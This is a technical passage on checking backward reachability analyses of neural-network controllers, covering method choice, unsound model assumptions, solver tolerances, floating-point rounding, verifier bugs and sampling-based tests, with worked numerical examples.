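The second test uses the box from guided partitioning, drawn around sampled states that reach the target in a given number of steps. Every valid box estimate for that step must contain this box. If it overlaps the initial set even though no simulated trajectory from that set collides, no single box can rule out a collision. The analyst should then use polytopes or split the target, since tighter bounds on the network won't help.

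The table gives a starting point for the remaining cases. M marks advice that rests on published measurements, and J marks judgement.

| Case | Try first | Stop when | Try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial set known, linear or nonlinear plant | CARV (M) | A box still touches the obstacle with the largest k that fits in memory, or trajectories pass on both sides (J) | A backward run from the obstacle (M), with time-matched forward sets as domains (J) |
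| Initial set unknown, linear plant, two or three variables | DRIP, for up to about five steps (M) | A round removes less than 1 percent of the volume (J) | A 2 × 2 cut of the target (M), or INVPROP for longer horizons (M) |
| Initial set unknown, linear plant, four or more variables | HyBReach-LP with guided cells (M) | Doubling the number of cells barely shrinks the box (J) | INVPROP (M), then target cuts along one or two variables (J) |
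| Initial set unknown, nonlinear plant | DRiPy, one step at a time (J) | A round removes less than 1 percent of the volume, or the solver reaches its time limit (J) | A symbolic problem that uses the stored boxes as domains, then target cuts (J) |

The measurements cover fewer systems than the categories do. The CARV measurements cover systems with two, three and six variables. The DRIP measurements cover only two-variable systems, so recommending DRIP for three variables is a judgement. The advice for larger linear systems rests on one six-variable quadrotor, which HyBReach-LP certified in less time than INVPROP took to compute its tighter box. DRiPy's published tests used symbolic analysis on systems with four and six variables, so recommending single steps first is also a judgement.

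For a nonlinear plant with a known initial set, the backward run can be short. Akinwande and colleagues used only two to five backward steps in FaBRIC.

For a system with twelve variables, forward analysis is the more realistic starting point (J). CLIPPER computed forward sets for a twelve-variable airplane in 14.6 seconds but couldn't solve a quadrotor problem of the same size (M).

This advice assumes that the analysis runs offline. For online use, the analyst should compute the BP estimates in advance and have the vehicle check whether its current state lies in any of them, which for a box takes only two comparisons per variable. Rober and colleagues propose this kind of check, but doing all the refinement beforehand is a judgement. If the obstacle is unknown until the vehicle meets it, a fast forward run from the current state is the better first choice (J). The vehicle also needs a safe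 fallback in case that run finishes without a proof. TTT's time budget can't serve as a real-time deadline, because a run can exceed it.

If a proof still fails after these steps, the controller may leave too little room for error. In the thesis proposal's example, a network trained to imitate another controller produces trajectories that pass very close to a speed limit. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* makes verification part of the training, so that the controller is easier to prove safe. Rober is developing a faster version that estimates reachable sets from simulations. In an early test it took 0.33 seconds, compared with 31.80 seconds for a symbolic calculation. These estimates can guide the training, but they can miss some trajectories, so the finished controller still needs a sound analysis.

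## Checking that a computed bound is sound

A certificate from backward analysis is usually a list of sets and a statement that the starting states lie outside them. The statement can be false even if the algorithm has been proved correct, because the model may omit some of the real system's behavior or the software may have a bug. Such mistakes often make the sets too small, so a faulty certificate can look like an unusually tight one.

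### Assumptions about the real system

Each row below changes one thing in the running example. The state in the third column reaches the target, [−0.5, 0.5], although the analysis classifies it as safe.

| Assumption | Reality | Wrongly cleared state | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control stays between −0.4 and 0 | Nothing clips the network's output | 0.95 gets a control of −0.475 and moves to 0.475 | Clipping in the deployed controller, or proven limits on its output |
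| There are no disturbances | A disturbance can shift the state by 0.1 | 1.1 moves to 0.45 | A disturbance range at least as wide as the real one |
| The plant model is exact | The actuator is 10 percent stronger | 1.05 moves to 0.4725 | Measured prediction errors, covered by a wider disturbance range |
| The controller knows the exact state | The sensor reads 0.1 too high | 1.05 moves to 0.475 | Sensor errors in the model |
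| The system starts in [2.4, 3], the set behind the forward bounds | It starts at 1.9 | 1.9 moves to 0.95, then 0.475 | Something that prevents other starts |

The disturbance, plant and sensor errors matter only if the estimate is tight. One pass of BReach-LP gives an upper limit of 1.214, which covers 1.05 and 1.1 by luck. Refinement removes this margin, so a tighter certificate requires a more careful model.

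The analysis misses any predecessor outside the operating region, so the region needs its own check. If every forward set computed from a given initial set lies inside the region up to the end of the horizon, the region is large enough for that initial set. Otherwise, the analyst can enlarge the region or treat leaving it as a second unsafe outcome.

When a certificate combines forward and backward runs, both must cover everything the real system can do. The simplest way to ensure this is to build both from one model, with the same clipping and disturbances. Limits on the state are easy to overlook, and Rober and colleagues clip the state in their nonlinear models but not in their linear ones, because clipping would make those nonlinear. Suppose a vehicle at position 0 has a modelled speed of 3 per step, but the real vehicle can't exceed 1.5. The unclipped model puts it at 3 after one step,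 past an obstacle between 1 and 2. A backward run with that model therefore marks the starting state as safe, even though the real vehicle would move to 1.5 and hit the obstacle.

### Solver limits and tolerances

A MILP solver tracks two numbers as it searches for the largest state in a BP set: the largest state it has found so far, and a limit that it has proved no state in the set can exceed. The true maximum lies between them. Suppose the solver runs out of time in the running example with a best state of 0.9 and a proven limit of 1.3. A box that ends at 1.3 is sound, but a box that ends at 0.9 would wrongly treat 0.95 as safe, even though that state moves to 0.475. Akinwande and colleagues report only proven limits for this reason. A reviewer should check that a reported bound is the proven limit even for runs that finished, since solvers commonly stop once the two numbers are close,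 even if they are not equal.

Solvers also tolerate small errors. A tolerance on the constraints mostly lets in extra states, which loosens the set but keeps it sound. A tolerance on optimality can make the set unsound. For example, a solver may stop when no variable can improve the result by more than a millionth per unit it moves. If a variable can still move by 10,000 units, the reported limit may be off by 0.01. Tight neuron bounds reduce this error by limiting how far variables can move.

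For a linear program, a reviewer can check the bound without trusting the solver, because any permitted multipliers give a valid bound, as Kotha and colleagues proved. In the running example, the best multiplier is 12/7, which gives an upper bound of 17/14. A reviewer who receives the rounded multiplier 1.714 and recomputes the bound with exact fractions gets 1.2145, which is slightly looser but still valid. The safe way to print 17/14 to three decimals is to round it up to 1.215, because 1.214 is below the optimum.

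### Rounding in the verifier and the controller

Bound propagation doesn't need a solver, but its additions and multiplications also round their results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right, this gives 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, because the 32-bit format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1.

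A verifier can guard against rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting bounds hold for the network as a mathematical function, but Szász and colleagues proved that they may not hold for the deployed network, which does its own rounding and may add numbers in a different order on different hardware. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A normally trained controller is unlikely to contain such a mechanism, but a network from an untrusted supplier could.

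In a closed loop, the analyst can treat the controller's rounding errors as another disturbance. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error in a sum of n numbers, added in any order, to about (n − 1)ε times the sum of their absolute values. In 32-bit arithmetic, ε is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The limit is about 4 for the example with 2²⁴, which is more than the difference between 0 and 1. For 100 numbers no larger than 1 in absolute value, it is about 0.0006. The analyst would have to add the errors from multiplication, carry the total through the later layers and widen the disturbance range to include the result. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error can be bounded.

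Another option is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the network's mathematical description. So far, software verifiers leave most such problems undecided. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of them on 912 problems. ESBMC made no errors in its basic configuration but decided only 162 problems. PeSCo wrongly declared between 10 and 27 programs correct, depending on its configuration.

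### False proofs from neural network verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated the effect of rounding in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They searched for images at the edge of what MIPVerify, a MILP-based verifier, would certify. Tiny random changes to these images then caused misclassifications that the verifier had ruled out. They also constructed a network for which CROWN returned a wrong result. These attacks exploit very small margins, so a certificate whose starting set lies far from every BP estimate is less vulnerable. But Jia and Rinard warn that adjusting a verifier's settings can't restore the guarantee, so the verifier has to account for rounding.

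Programming errors can be much larger. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the property being tested but that standard attacks can't find. Any verifier that reports one of these properties as proved is wrong, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all did this.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library that mishandled some average-pooling layers, which image networks use to shrink their inputs. The developers have since fixed the bug. Nobody found the exact cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspected the connection to an external solver. None of the tested verifiers gave a false proof for the fully connected networks, the type that most controllers in this field use. However, the shared bug means that agreement between two verifiers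 is weak evidence unless they use different code.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eight of the 13 tools still received at least one penalty for an incorrect result. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, eight of them on SoundnessBench problems, and α,β-CROWN received one, also on SoundnessBench. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure how often tools give false proofs. Agate's 955 penalties, for example, came at least partly from a late bug in how it wrote its counterexamples.

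Tools could avoid much of this uncertainty by returning a proof that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal for the competition. Some verifiers already produce such proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that the methods for producing them each work only with a specific verifier.

### Tests with simulated trajectories

A reviewer can test a backward analysis against known answers without training any special networks. The reviewer picks a state x, simulates one step and places a tiny target set around the result. The computed backprojection set must contain x. Thousands of these tests take little time if the analysis is fast. The same method works over several steps.

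The next test is to sample states outside the certificate's t-step estimate but inside its operating region, simulate t steps, and check whether any land in the target at step t. A state that arrives earlier or later belongs to a different set. If any state does land in the target at step t, either the software is wrong or the simulation breaks one of the assumptions. A landing right at the target's edge may be due to rounding. The 2026 competition handles this by putting counterexamples whose outputs meet the requirement only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in a separate category, where they can't overturn another tool's proof.

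Random samples can also test the relaxation directly. At every sampled state in the relaxation domain, the controller's output must lie between its linear bounds. This check can reveal an error even if very few states lead to the target.

If the analysis used forward sets, the reviewer should repeat it without them. The new sets will usually be larger, and the reviewer can simulate the states that only they contain. A state that reaches the target reveals an error only if it also lies in the correct forward set for that time. This check would catch the earlier mistake of using the forward set for time 1 to check for a hit at time 3. The run without forward sets contains the state 0.7, which lies in the correct forward set, [0.6, 0.75], and moves to 0.35.

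### What sampling can't show

Testing can prove that something is wrong, but not that the sets are sound. The bad guess at the start of the running example missed the dangerous states between 0.8 and 1. Those states fill 1 percent of the region [−10, 10], so 1,000 random samples would almost certainly include one. But in a system with six state variables, a missed box one-tenth as wide as the region in every direction fills only a millionth of the region, and a million random samples would have a 37 percent chance of missing the box completely.

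If none of a million sampled states is dangerous, the analyst can say with 95 percent confidence that dangerous states fill less than about three millionths of the region. With six variables, they could still fill a box 12 percent as wide as the region in each direction.

Searching for counterexamples with gradients works better than random sampling, but it can also fail. Attacks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each failed to find Zhou and colleagues' hidden counterexamples in networks with at most 75 inputs. In the two networks they examined closely, the average distance from a counterexample to a correctly classified input was less than 0.001. Ordinary training isn't designed to create such small pockets of errors, but it doesn't rule them out.

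SobolBox, one of the competition's tools, reports a property as proven when sampling and local searches find no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". On a set of 21 image-generation problems, it received credit for nine proofs and ten counterexamples, and penalties for the other two. NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each found 12 counterexamples, so SobolBox probably missed violations in the two penalized problems.

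Sampling is also unreliable for measuring the volume of a very small set. If the true BP set fills a millionth of the region, a million samples will hit it once on average. The chance of no hits is 37 percent, of one hit 37 percent, and of two or more 26 percent. The estimated volume in these cases is zero, about right, or at least double the true volume. An approximation ratio divides by this estimate, so it could be infinite or at most half its true value. Reducing the typical error to 10 percent takes about 100 hits, or 100 million samples.

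Sampling inside the computed estimate is much more efficient. If the estimate is 1.46 times the size of the true set, about 68 percent of the samples will fall in the true set, and a million samples will give the ratio to within about 0.1 percent. But this method can't detect dangerous states outside the estimate.

### Empty sets and sets that stop shrinking

An empty estimate can show that no state reaches the target in t steps. Then no state reaches it in t + 1 steps either, because the system would have to pass through a state t steps away from the target. The analysis can stop there, as long as the system stays inside the operating region. But if the estimate depends on time-matched forward sets, an empty result rules out only one hit time.

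An empty estimate can also indicate a mistake, such as mismatched units or a target outside the region. A quick check is to look for a target state that the controller doesn't move. Such a state belongs to the BP set for every number of steps, so no valid estimate can be empty. In the running example, every state from −0.5 to 0 is in the target and isn't moved by the controller.

The analyst can treat a set as empty only if the solver has proved that the constraints have no solution. Running out of time without finding one isn't enough. With INVPROP, contradictory bounds prove that the set is empty, but a contradiction of 10⁻⁹ could easily be a rounding error, so the analyst should require a clearly larger one. A box with zero volume may still contain states, for example if one variable can take only a single value.

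Refinement can stop shrinking a set because the first domain was bad or because the method has reached its limit, so a set that has stopped shrinking may still be unsound or loose. Comparing the estimate with the box around sampled dangerous states, as in guided partitioning, can show whether the estimate is tight, but it can't prove that the estimate is sound.

### A one-step set inside the obstacle

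If the one-step estimate P̄ lies entirely inside the obstacle T, then no trajectory that starts outside T ever enters it. The proof is by induction on the time k.

- **Start:** x₀ is outside T by assumption.
- **Next step:** Suppose x_k is outside T. If x_{k+1} were in T, then x_k would be a state that enters T in one step, so it would lie in P̄. But P̄ lies inside T, which contradicts the assumption that x_k is outside T. So x_{k+1} is outside T as well.

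For example, if a closed loop doubles the state at every step and the target is [−0.5, 0.5], the one-step backprojection set is [−0.25, 0.25]. This lies inside the target, so the system can't enter the target from outside. With disturbances of up to 0.1, the set grows to [−0.3, 0.3] and the proof still works. With disturbances of up to 0.6, it grows to [−0.55, 0.55], and the proof fails because a state outside the target, such as 0.52, could enter it.

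The ground robot certificate relies on this rule, which requires conditions that a finite-horizon proof doesn't. The controller, the plant and the disturbance range must stay the same forever. P̄ must contain all predecessors of T, so the analyst can't use a forward set for a single time as the domain. If P̄ covers only an operating region, the analyst must also prove that the system never leaves that region, and can do this by showing that every state in the region but outside T moves to a state in the region.

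A similar proof can work when the one-step set extends beyond the obstacle. Suppose the N-step estimate lies inside T. If a trajectory is in T at time k, it was in T at time k − N, and so on back to some time r smaller than N. The starting state is therefore in T or in the r-step BP set. So a system that starts outside T and outside the estimates for 1 to N − 1 steps never enters T.

For example, suppose a closed loop rotates the plane by 90 degrees and stretches it by a factor of 1.5 at every step. The obstacle is centred on the origin, 4 wide and 2 tall. Its one-step set is 1.33 wide and 2.67 tall, so it extends beyond the obstacle at the top and bottom. The two-step set is 1.78 wide and 0.89 tall, which fits inside the obstacle. A system that starts outside both the obstacle and the one-step set will never enter the obstacle.
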